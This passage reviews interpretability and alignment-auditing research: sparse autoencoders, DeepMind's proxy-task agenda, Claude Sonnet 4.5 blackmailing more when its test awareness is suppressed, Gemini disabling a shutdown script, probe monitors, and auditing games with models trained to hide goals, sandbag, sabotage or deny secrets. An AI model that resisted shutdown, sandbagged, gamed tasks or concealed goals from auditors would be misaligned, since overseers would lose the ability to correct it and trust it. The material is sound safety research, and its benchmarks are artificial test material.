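Smith and colleagues announced that they would deprioritise fundamental SAE research, and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. They did not think their own experiment was enough to justify this. They were persuaded by the series of failures across probing, steering and unlearning, together with known defects in SAE features, such as absorption, where a general feature stays inactive on cases that a more specific feature has taken over. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, but thought that convincing uses would have been easier to find if SAEs were a major advance.

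Peng and colleagues replied that the negative results are a poor guide to the method's value because, in each task, the researcher names a concept beforehand and then detects it, steers towards it or removes it. An SAE has no natural advantage in such tasks, since a reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activation. But when the researcher doesn't know which concept matters, an SAE supplies a long list of candidates to search. Errors also do less harm in this case, because the researcher can check each candidate directly.

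This explains the pattern of results fairly well, and it is close to Google DeepMind's own position. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls SAEs powerful for unsupervised discovery, but recommends building a dataset when the target is already clear. The remaining disagreement is about how valuable discovery is. Peng and colleagues accept that someone could think the most important problems involve known concepts.

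Marks put about 35% of interpretability's expected value in finding unexpected problems and the larger share in cases where people know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. Marks's example was a classifier that guesses people's occupations from their biographies and relies partly on gender. Marks and colleagues had used SAE features to remove this reliance without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later proved to work well too, and Marks accepted this as a sign that the task had been easier than it looked.

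### Gemma Scope 2 and the method in 2026

Google DeepMind went on building SAEs for other people to use. Its *Gemma Scope 2*, released in December 2025, covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. It includes SAEs for every layer, and transcoders, which predict the output of part of a network from its input and so describe a step of computation instead of a single activation. The training method also addresses absorption and features that are active too often. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that fundamental research on such tools remains a low priority for the Google DeepMind team.

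Researchers elsewhere now use the collection to examine the method itself. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), for instance, tests whether the automatic labels still fit when a text changes language, script or wording. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that similar behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Researchers can tolerate this when they use an SAE to suggest ideas, but it is hard to reconcile with the hope of finding a model's true concepts.

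Other scores are not automatically better measures than reconstruction error. Smith and colleagues point out that an SAE could score well on the average readability of its dictionary items by filling most of the dictionary with rare word pairs. If 990 of 1,000 items each represented a rare word pair, and the other 10 were unreadable but represented everything else, 99% of the dictionary would be readable, yet the unreadable items would dominate the description of almost every input. Weighting each item's readability by how often the item is active exposes this problem.

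Practical tests can be misleading too. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with either the encoder or the dictionary directions fixed at random values, and others whose directions could move only a limited distance from a random start. These restricted versions scored 0.69 against 0.72 for normal SAEs at detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted edits to what a model recalls. The limited-movement version isn't entirely random, since a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of 0.6. Still, good scores on tests that barely separate normal SAEs from restricted ones are weak evidence that the normal ones have found real features.

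A team testing a new method therefore needs to compare it with both a strong simple alternative and a deliberately weakened version of the method, on a task where it could plausibly outperform them. For SAEs, that probably means scoring how well they help researchers make discoveries. Movva and colleagues showed one way to do this by using an SAE to propose which properties of news headlines attract readers, then testing the proposals statistically. Peng and colleagues report that the SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, including prompting a language model, and that human raters found them more helpful. But the experiment measured discoveries about headlines, and a comparable score for discoveries about a model would need some independent way of knowing what the model computes.

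## Google DeepMind: choosing problems by testable tasks

After disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed how it chose all its projects. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out the procedure. It starts from the goal of making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, where AGI roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The team wants its work to help with that goal within about ten years, and it especially values work that would help within two to five, since it thinks AGI could arrive that soon. Someone who mainly wants to understand networks has less reason to adopt the whole procedure, but the team would still urge them to check their insights against objective tasks.

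### From a goal to a task

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes choosing a problem as a series of filters. The team starts with everything that might help AGI go well and keeps what it considers essential to that outcome. It then narrows these problems to those that interpretability researchers are better suited to than other people, and finally to those it can study on today's models. These researchers' skills include working with activations, investigating at length why a model did something, and finding explanations that nobody had thought of. A project can use these skills without resembling reverse-engineering.

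Researchers planning a focused project start with a theory of change, which is an account of how the work could help. They narrow this to a stepping-stone goal, called a North Star, and then to a proxy task. The North Star usually concerns future models, so they can't test it directly, but they can run the proxy task now.

| Theory of change | North Star | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how well aligned future models are | Stop models acting differently when tested | Take a current model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, and suppress the difference |
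| Catch an AI that schemes against its developers | Identify hidden goals in powerful future systems | Train a model to have a known goal and ask researchers who don't know it to find it |
| Catch an AI that schemes against its developers | Detect deception in future systems | Detect lies in natural settings, such as a model's answer when someone asks whether it faked its test results |

Once researchers have a task, they try the simplest methods first. These include prompting, reading the chain of thought, probes, steering, and prefilling, in which researchers write the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue. The team recommends spending a few days on these methods before trying anything elaborate, and turning to new methods only where the standard ones have failed.

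Exploratory projects begin without a task. Researchers choose a setting that probably resembles future systems in important ways, such as a reasoning model or a deployed model that has misbehaved, and follow their curiosity for a fixed period. The team aims for two weeks and allows one extension. At the end, researchers look for a proxy task that would confirm what they think they have found, and if they can't find one, they move on. The team does not recommend toy models or tiny language models for open exploration, because researchers can too easily spend the time on quirks that larger models lack. The circuits programme, by contrast, preferred whatever was small enough to study rigorously.

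### What counts as a good proxy

The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would change your mind about progress towards the North Star. Reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders failed this test.

A more practical task, such as lie detection, can fail this standard too. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 lies, and the model writes that it ought to lie before 90 of them. A detector that searches for such admissions scores 90%, but it would miss every lie from a model that planned to deceive without admitting it. Anyone who noticed this would learn very little from the score.

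A proxy task can also measure understanding. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls its refusals, ablating that direction should make the model answer harmful requests, which researchers can check. The team wants such predictions to be about the model's behaviour. Finding that a vector built from prompts about evaluation changes how often the model resorts to blackmail is stronger evidence than finding an SAE feature that appears to represent evaluation awareness and affects the model's computation.

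Nanda has since proposed "task gaming" as a proxy for real misalignment. A model games a task when its actions appear to complete the task but don't. Current models do this often, so researchers have many examples to study. The proxy passes the team's own test only if future misalignment would have similar causes, which researchers can't determine from today's models.

### The priorities in the companion post

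Google DeepMind's companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* (2025), uses the procedure to choose research areas and emphasises explaining apparent misalignment. If a model inserts a security flaw into important monitoring code, its developers need to know whether it was scheming or confused, and they may have to persuade others to act on the answer. The post argues that this is more tractable than proving that a model is aligned, because investigators need evidence about only one incident.

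Interpretability can also help other kinds of safety research. Researchers can compare a model before and after a safety technique to see what the technique changed, or study what would make a chain of thought stop being informative. The post also includes interventions on training in this category, though it warns that better training data is a very strong alternative.

Another priority is monitors that use little compute. They matter for AI control, which tries to get useful work out of a model safely even if the model is misaligned. A probe adds very little computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed. If an activation has 5,000 entries, a linear probe needs about 5,000 multiplications for each token (a word or piece of a word), while a separate monitoring model with a billion parameters needs about a billion. A company could therefore run probes on everything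 and send only what they flag to a slower monitor that uses more compute.

The post calls reasoning models extremely neglected. Most interpretability tools analyse one forward pass, the run through a network's layers that produces a single token. A model with about 50 layers can perform roughly 100 sequential steps in one pass. Over a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens, it can perform about 100,000, because each token feeds into the passes that follow.

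Suppose a model spends 50 sentences on a wrong approach to a mathematics problem, writes "Wait", finds its mistake, and solves the problem in 40 more sentences. The forward pass that produces the final answer probably copies it from the earlier text. The hard part may have been noticing the mistake, planning the second approach, or carrying it out. Researchers can't use gradient-based methods to trace the answer back through the whole text, because the model chose each token by a random draw and those methods don't work through random draws. If researchers edit one sentence and keep the rest, they are studying text the model would not have written. They could instead let the model continue from the edit, but the reasoning that follows may then be completely different.

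Repeated sampling partly solves this problem. Researchers generate, say, 100 continuations from just before a sentence and 100 from just after it. If 40 of the first set and 85 of the second reach the right answer, the sentence raised the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.85. This identifies a sentence worth studying but does not explain how the model came to write it.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

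The team's main example is work by Lindsey's group at Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the measured rate of misalignment fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model was much better than its predecessors at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one.

As Nanda describes the method, the researchers told the model in one prompt that it was in a test and in another that it was talking to a real user. They took the difference between the two sets of activations and subtracted it while the model took the alignment tests. Misalignment rose to about 8%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, no more elaborate method, including SAEs, did better. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes another part of Anthropic's work, in which researchers picked out features that had become much more salient during alignment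 training and steered against some of them.

The case fits the procedure well. Nobody can test future models for evaluation awareness yet, and Sonnet 4.5 was one of the best stand-ins available. The usual remedy is better test data, but it is hard to write convincing tests for a model that can recognise text written by a language model. Lindsey's group succeeded despite a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals.

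However, the team notes a possible confound in a footnote. The subtracted vector might contain concepts related to misalignment as well as the belief that this is a test, just as removing "French" in the earlier two-number example also removed part of "formal". The steering itself could then have caused some or all of the bad behaviour. The team doubts that this happened, but it also reports that several other steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning the test without leading it to blackmail anyone. If awareness of the test were the only thing preventing blackmail, every vector that removed the awareness should have led to blackmail. The other vectors may have removed only the remarks and left the awareness in place, or the vector that led to blackmail may have done something extra, and we can't determine which from the model's remarks alone.

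Later work on Gemini makes the 8% figure even harder to interpret. In *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* (2026), Google DeepMind found that Gemini sometimes takes undesired actions while reasoning explicitly that the situation is contrived, and that this reasoning can make such actions more frequent. Gemini often treats the situation as a puzzle that calls for an unconventional solution, or as a simulation without consequences. For such a model, suppressing evaluation awareness could lower the measured rate of misalignment. Researchers therefore have to find out how a model interprets a test's purpose before they can say which way its awareness biases the result.

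### Gemini's resistance to shutdown

Investigating the shutdown case required no access to activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through a series of mathematics problems in a computer terminal, running a command to fetch each one. A message warned it that running the command again would lead to a shutdown before it had finished the series. The model could find and disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown.

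In an interview recorded in July 2025, Nanda told Robert Wiblin that a colleague began by reading the model's chain of thought. According to this reasoning, a shutdown would stop Gemini from finishing the problems. In some runs, the reasoning included a guess that the script was the real task, since the mathematics was so easy. The team used the reasoning only as a source of hypotheses, because written reasoning can mislead. In another study Nanda worked on, researchers asked models whether magnesium or aluminium has the larger atomic number, then swapped the order of the two names. The models sometimes gave contradictory answers, each with plausible reasoning.

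To test the hypothesis, the team changed the prompt. Resistance fell to zero when they told Gemini that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, and also when they promised that another model would finish the problems. Gemini also complied when told that its operators would wipe the machine, delete the model and replace it. A drive for self-preservation should have made resistance more likely in that version, so Gemini's compliance is good evidence that conflicting instructions caused the resistance.

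The explanation may apply only to Gemini. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that the research group Palisade tried the clarified prompt on some of OpenAI's Codex models, which still occasionally resisted shutdown. The team suspects that models specialised for coding may treat the script as another puzzle to solve, but it can't investigate because the models are closed. Even when conflicting instructions are the cause, an agent that disables a shutdown script is a practical problem, because operators won't foresee every conflict.

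### Telling a base model when to backtrack

The third case began as exploration. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, wanted to know what reasoning training adds to a base model, meaning a model that has only learned to predict text. They compared the two models' predictions for each token of the reasoning model's text, using a measure called KL divergence:

KL = Σ *p* × ln(*p*/*q*)

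Here *p* is the reasoning model's probability for each possible next token, and *q* is the base model's. In a simplified case, there are only two possibilities, "Wait" and anything else. If the reasoning model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.50 and the base model gives it 0.48, the divergence is about 0.0008. If the base model instead gives it 0.01, the divergence is about 1.6.

The two models hardly differed on most tokens. The large differences came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back over its work. When the base model continued from that word, it backtracked reasonably well. This suggested that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at judging when to do it.

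To test this, the researchers built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text while the reasoning model processed it and occasionally triggered backtracking with a steering vector. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage, so the prediction about behaviour succeeded. The researchers found the task after the insight, which the procedure allows.

The ability the base model lacks could still be substantial. Deciding when to backtrack may require noticing an error in the working, and the reasoning model still did that part. The base model supplied everything else, so the experiment is better evidence of where the two models differ than of how either solves a problem.

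### Curiosity and the theory of change

Lindsey's own style of research, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes with his help, is looser than the one his work illustrates. His team of five picks an interesting question or behaviour and experiments freely until it understands what is going on. He finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not much help before then. The evaluation-awareness work began when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in deployment, and the model blackmailed more. So the agenda's best-known success supports using simple methods and choosing important settings, but is little evidence for choosing a proxy task first.

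In another of Lindsey's projects, led by Christina Lu, the researchers set out to learn what a chatbot's Assistant persona is. They worked for a month or two without a definite goal before they noticed that the direction along which the activations varied most seemed to measure how much the model was acting as the Assistant. They then had a task, which was to test whether holding the model at the Assistant end of that direction made it harder to jailbreak. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project. The Google DeepMind team attributes such successes to good judgement and early access to new models, where there is a lot left to discover, and doesn't expect most researchers to have either advantage.

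Richard Ngo, in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, objected to starting from a theory of change. He argued that major discoveries are rarely compatible with one, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories of mechanics and evolution would make possible, least of all before they had developed them. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Their larger disagreement was about engineering without a principled understanding of intelligence. Ngo doubts that it reliably reduces the risk from AI and thinks it can easily do harm. If he is right, good results on proxy tasks offer little reassurance. Shah expects the sum of such engineering work to reduce the risk substantially.

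In its published reply, the team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and that part of the field should pursue it. But the team argues that researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, so the next researcher to choose a project should lean towards pragmatism. This argument depends on how researchers now divide their time, and the team gives only its impression of that, without a count.

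Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, responded to the agenda by saying that he wants interpretability researchers to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even without a practical reason. He used the history of Venetian glass as an example. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were selling spectacles, an extremely useful product. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope, and the Venetian Senate doubled his salary because the telescope made distant ships visible hours earlier. He then pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing of practical interest, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

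A reader pointed out that Galileo's curiosity wasn't idle, because he hoped to learn something about whether the Earth orbits the Sun, and Bau agreed and revised the text. In the revised account, Galileo would probably have met the team's demand for validation easily, since he had a clear question and an observation that bore on it. But he would have failed the earlier filter, which asks how the answer will help. Bau therefore disagrees with the team mostly about what research is for, and evidence about proxy tasks won't resolve that disagreement.

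### Over-optimised proxies and black-box baselines

The team accepts that proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. It advises researchers to look for ways their proxy could fail to measure progress towards the North Star, to test on different data, and to change the task when it no longer reflects that goal. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the agenda but calls this risk its main weakness, because the advice includes no method for telling when a proxy has stopped reflecting the goal.

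The Sonnet case shows how easily this could happen. If researchers tried 20 steering vectors and kept the one that produced the most misalignment, they would tend to select a vector that itself causes misalignment, and would then report an inflated rate. The team's remedy is to choose a vector by whether it suppresses evaluation awareness, not by its misalignment score, which removes the worst of the problem. But several vectors suppress the model's remarks about testing and have different effects on blackmail, so the researchers still need some other reason to trust one of them.

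Another worry is that comparison with black-box baselines may crowd out the study of mechanisms. Work on activations is slow, and prompting improves whenever models do. If a project must beat prompting to continue, research that teaches people something about a network without improving a score will tend to stop. The team answers that a new method should have to beat the baselines, but a new explanation only has to make predictions that come true. This distinction is reasonable, but it protects explanations less than it seems to, because the team also holds that most of the safety value of current work lies in methods. The team thinks most facts about today's models won't matter because future models will be too different.

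Recent comparisons suggest that the worry is realistic:

- *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared ways of describing how two models differ. An improved method that relies on a language model to compare their replies did about as well as an SAE-based one at producing interesting hypotheses that held up on new data.
- Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.
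- *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) points the other way. An agent that could see how fine-tuning had changed a model's activations was more than twice as good as prompting agents at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times better on specific details. Narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually strong traces, however, so the advantage may shrink for models trained on more varied data.

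A commenter on the agenda also argued that prefilling works well partly because current models don't check for it, and more capable ones might. A black-box method could therefore win the comparison on today's models but lose it on the systems the work is meant for. The commenter proposed training models to check for prefilling and repeating the comparison. Nanda replied that he would accept a model built to test one narrow thing, but preferred a real model wherever one offered a good proxy.

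### What the team produced in 2026

The team's 2026 work supports the advice to try simple methods first, and gives some support to the choice of priorities. It provides less evidence on whether a proxy task should come before the research.

The clearest practical result is in monitoring. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that the interpretability team worked on probes and helped deploy Google's production defences against misuse. Installing the probes was complex because they affect many parts of the system that serves the model. Shah and Farquhar credit Google's safety framework with starting that work well before anyone needed the result. Persuading engineers to take on such work is a harder test of a method than most benchmarks. Still, people who misuse a model don't control its activations, whereas a scheming model might, so success against misuse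 is only partial evidence that probes would catch scheming.

Work on apparent misalignment continued under the name "model forensics". *Why Did My Model Do That?* covers models that reported wrongdoing, deceived people about sabotaged evaluations, took shortcuts, or deliberately underperformed. The Kimi experiments described earlier are part of the same research, and in both the true motive was unknown.

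The team could check its answers more directly when it built agents to find differences between two models. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an agent writes its own prompts, compares the replies, and has up to ten turns to find a consistent difference or report that there is none. It has no access to the models' activations or chains of thought. When it compared Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it found that one model used only male heroes in stories about brave professionals and kept naming them Elias Thorne.

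To test the agent against known answers, the researchers gave a model secret instructions, such as avoiding the letter "e" whenever a prompt contained quotation marks. The agent often found the odd behaviour but was worse at working out what triggered it. When it compared two copies of the same model, it rarely reported differences. It also did better on subtle changes than a similar agent that could examine only one model, so comparing models helped.

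The agent failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. It reported that the model wrote shorter replies with less formatting, but missed the assumption about gender. Google DeepMind blamed the test, because the training had evidently changed much else about the model and spot checks suggested that the reported differences were real. That explanation is plausible, but it shows how much freedom the rule about replacing bad proxies gives the people applying it. Someone worried about the planted behaviour would still not have found it with this agent.

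Shah and Farquhar write that the agents have already helped several projects on aligning Gemini. A simple comparison also gave the team an unexpected result. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had been through only the first stage of training and gave them supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example replies. On tests of misalignment, refusals and cheating, these models scored remarkably like the finished ones, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The team limits the claim to Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that the obvious next step, filtering bad examples out of the fine-tuning data, often works surprisingly poorly, and considers seven possible reasons.

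Neither the diffing agents nor the fine-tuning comparison used activations. They are good evidence that people trained in interpretability can do useful safety work, but much weaker evidence that these people are useful because they look inside models. There is also no comparison group, so nobody knows what the same researchers would have achieved by following Lindsey's approach or by continuing to reverse-engineer networks.

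The balance could change if models stop reasoning in readable text. Shah and Farquhar describe preparing for such models as a key goal of the team's interpretability work. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma (and why it matters)* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, June 2026) examines a model that produces text by diffusion, refining many tokens together instead of writing them one at a time. Part of the assessment uses opaque serial depth, which estimates how much sequential computation a model can do without passing through anything people can read. The greater this depth, the less an investigator can expect to learn from reading the model's reasoning, the method on the team's list that takes the least effort.

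## Auditing games: finding a goal hidden in a model

In an auditing game, a red team trains a model to have a hidden goal, and a blue team looks for that goal without knowing what the red team did. This search is one of Google DeepMind's proxy tasks. The model is a model organism, meaning one deliberately trained to have a known property, so the organisers can check the blue team's answer.

### The game with four teams

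Most later auditing games build on one that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic and reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Four teams of people investigated one model, and three found its hidden goal.

Marks and colleagues trained their model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and to hide this goal. A reward model is a second network that developers often use to train a chatbot. It scores the chatbot's answers, and the developers adjust the chatbot to score higher. Because a reward model only approximates what people want, a chatbot can exploit its errors.

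*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that first learned from text including documents about a fictional study at the University of Oxford. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The model then learned to act on 47 of these biases while concealing the reason.

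The red team could check what it had made because it had left out five biases. The model would be expected to show those five if it had the goal of getting high scores, but not if it had only learned the other 47 as separate habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and found that their version acted on biases they had left out. One bias also gave the model a reason for secrecy, because the documents claimed that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit to such flaws.

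Marks and colleagues found that the model was more likely to reveal something about the biases when it wasn't writing as the assistant. It did so in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person description of an assistant. Even low rates like these are useful because sampling takes little compute. At 11.4%, 20 samples have a 91% chance of including at least one revealing text, though the investigator still has to recognise it.

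Sparse autoencoders also exposed the goal through features that were active while the model responded. But Marks and colleagues had trained their autoencoder on the invented documents as well, an advantage that an auditor of an unfamiliar model might not have. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the interpretability tools that succeeded in this game did so by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour to the training data.

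Once the researchers had trained the rebuilt model not to confess, neither way of avoiding the assistant's voice worked. Using an SAE trained only on ordinary text, they did find a feature that was active whenever the model exploited a bias. But in the original Llama, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical writing, and the researchers weren't sure that finding it would have led an auditor to the goal.

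### Agents as auditors

People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first attempt, but AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) let an agent chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, and set it the task that the four teams had faced. The agent found the goal in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, and when the researchers pooled the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%. They had also used this game while developing the agent, so both figures may be too high.

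Repeated runs showed that the agents' success depended on the SAE's training data. They succeeded with an SAE trained on the target model's own training data but failed with one trained on text without the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful SAE was essentially a complicated search engine for incriminating text.

Results from their own agents give some support to this. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. They did better than agents with all the training data, which mostly searched the later stages. With no training data, agents won less than 3% of the time using older tools, and 12–15% using natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words.

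A developer has its own training data, so searching that data is a valid way to audit a model. But real training data may contain no document that describes the model's goal. If the goal arose from thousands of slightly flawed rewards, for example, there would be nothing obvious to search for.

### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested a simpler skill, which was finding one fact that a model uses but denies knowing. They trained three kinds of model:

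- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- Another follows an extra instruction that arrives in a simple code (Base64), and refuses to reveal what the instruction was.
- The last answers every question as if it knew the user's gender, and denies knowing it.

A small language model acted as the auditor. It was told what type of secret to look for and given a conversation and the output of one tool. When the prompts asked for the secret directly, black-box methods worked best. Prefilling the audited model's reply with words like "My secret is:", or having it write the user's turn, let the auditor succeed more than 90% of the time on the coded instruction and the user's gender. Tools that read activations, including SAEs, did better than giving the auditor the conversation alone, but worse than the black-box methods. Almost none of the methods worked on the secret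 word.

Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the white-box tools had weaker results because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may not represent the secret at that moment.

The researchers also ran the white-box tools on the original model, which had no secret. The output didn't help the auditor, except on the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. This control shows that the useful information came from the secret and not from the auditor's guesswork. In an earlier draft, however, the researchers had trained two of the models on secret-related text without mixing in unrelated conversations, which made the white-box tools look unrealistically effective.

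### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a much larger collection of 56 models. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The stronger method reduced the confession rate of the models trained on documents from about 51% of test prompts to about 2%.

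The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten predictions, and a run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
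| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools helped most on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models trained on conversations and given the same weaker training. On models given the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Each of the four groups has 14 models, so the gains and losses nearly cancel overall. These averages include honesty steering, which made models admit to faults they didn't have. The best white-box tools beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

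In one group, for example, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. With an SAE added, it found the bias in 8 runs, because it saw features about regulation and AI governance and asked about policy. With activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations, it found the bias in 14. But it found the bias in 15 runs using prefilling with a helper, so even here a developer would not have needed access to the model's internals.

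These results partly measure the agent's skill. One model cheats at programming by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE listed features for the input and output formats of competition problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about coding. Agents given the raw-text tool without a helper did not use it at all in two thirds of runs. A more capable agent might do much better with the same tools. The white-box tools also had no helpers of this kind, although the researchers spent considerable effort filtering the tools' output.

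Some audits may fail because the target model rarely shows its hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. Each had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an untrained model. Only seven passed.

### Games with innocent models

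Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, and an agent can make nine false predictions without penalty. An auditor that flags everything as suspicious could do well on such a test but be useless to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that UK AISI ran, in which the auditors, called the blue team, could lose by being too suspicious of honest models. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid their abilities during tests. The other three performed honestly but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and no more than 50% to each honest model, with evidence that a referee found clear.

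After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompting and probes, the blue team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It had missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three honest models. Deception probes pointed to a sandbagger on many tasks, but the distracting habits also triggered them. In a second phase, the team could also train the models, and training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models as well, so the team still got only two of the five right, the same score it would have earned by accusing all of them.

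*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result on an easier problem. One person, working with an automated agent, examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two that were not, and classified all five correctly within two hours. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. The evidence came from the models' behaviour and written reasoning, so the result supports Anthropic's audits but not interpretability. Working alone, the agent flagged only one saboteur. It produced about 2,100 transcripts and usually noticed the sabotage in individual ones, but left out the evidence when it summarised them all.

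### Are planted goals too easy to find?

Narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's activations. This is a problem for an auditing game meant to represent ordinary training, where a goal might develop gradually alongside everything else the model learns.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much the planting method matters. The researchers used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One method was closer to ordinary development because it altered some of the data in a stage of the model's original training instead of adding a stage afterwards. Models made this way were usually among the hardest to interpret.

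The researchers then trained new models to imitate the outputs of the quirky ones. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases in the directly trained models but only 16.3% in the imitators, although both groups showed the behaviour about equally often. The red team's choice of training method can therefore cut a tool's score by more than half. Mixing in unrelated data, the precaution Cywiński and colleagues took, did not reliably make quirks harder to find. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it in two and changed it little in four.

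These models had only about a billion parameters, and none of the quirks arose naturally, so the experiment can't show how hard a natural goal would be to find. A natural goal might sometimes be easier to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained sandbagging in directly, whereas a model that reasoned its way to sandbagging might reveal this in its chain of thought. Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether a tool that does better on planted behaviours would also do better on natural ones, which seems right on present evidence.

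Another limit of auditing games is that the red team, even with better planting, doesn't know everything the model learned besides the planted goal. A blue team can stop once it finds that goal, but a developer has to ask whether the model has another.

An audit that finds nothing may not be very reassuring either. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, and expects its audit to find such a goal 42% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.058/0.958, or about 6%. If the audit could find 90% of hidden goals, the chance would fall to about 1%. Both figures assume that real goals are as easy to find as planted ones.

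### What a stronger test would require

The number of innocent models matters more than the games so far might suggest. Treutlein and colleagues had two and their auditor accused neither, but an auditor who wrongly accuses 77% of innocent models would still clear both about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 5%, an auditor would have to clear 59 innocent models without a mistake. A convincing test would therefore need at least 59 controls and a similar number of models with planted goals. It would also need the following rules:

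- **Blinding.** Auditors do not know how many models have planted goals, what kind of goals they are or how the red team planted them. Graders do not know which tools an auditor used, and they fix the marking scheme beforehand.
- **Controls.** The innocent models go through the same amount and style of training as the others, and some acquire harmless oddities. Otherwise auditors could win by detecting that somebody had fine-tuned a model.
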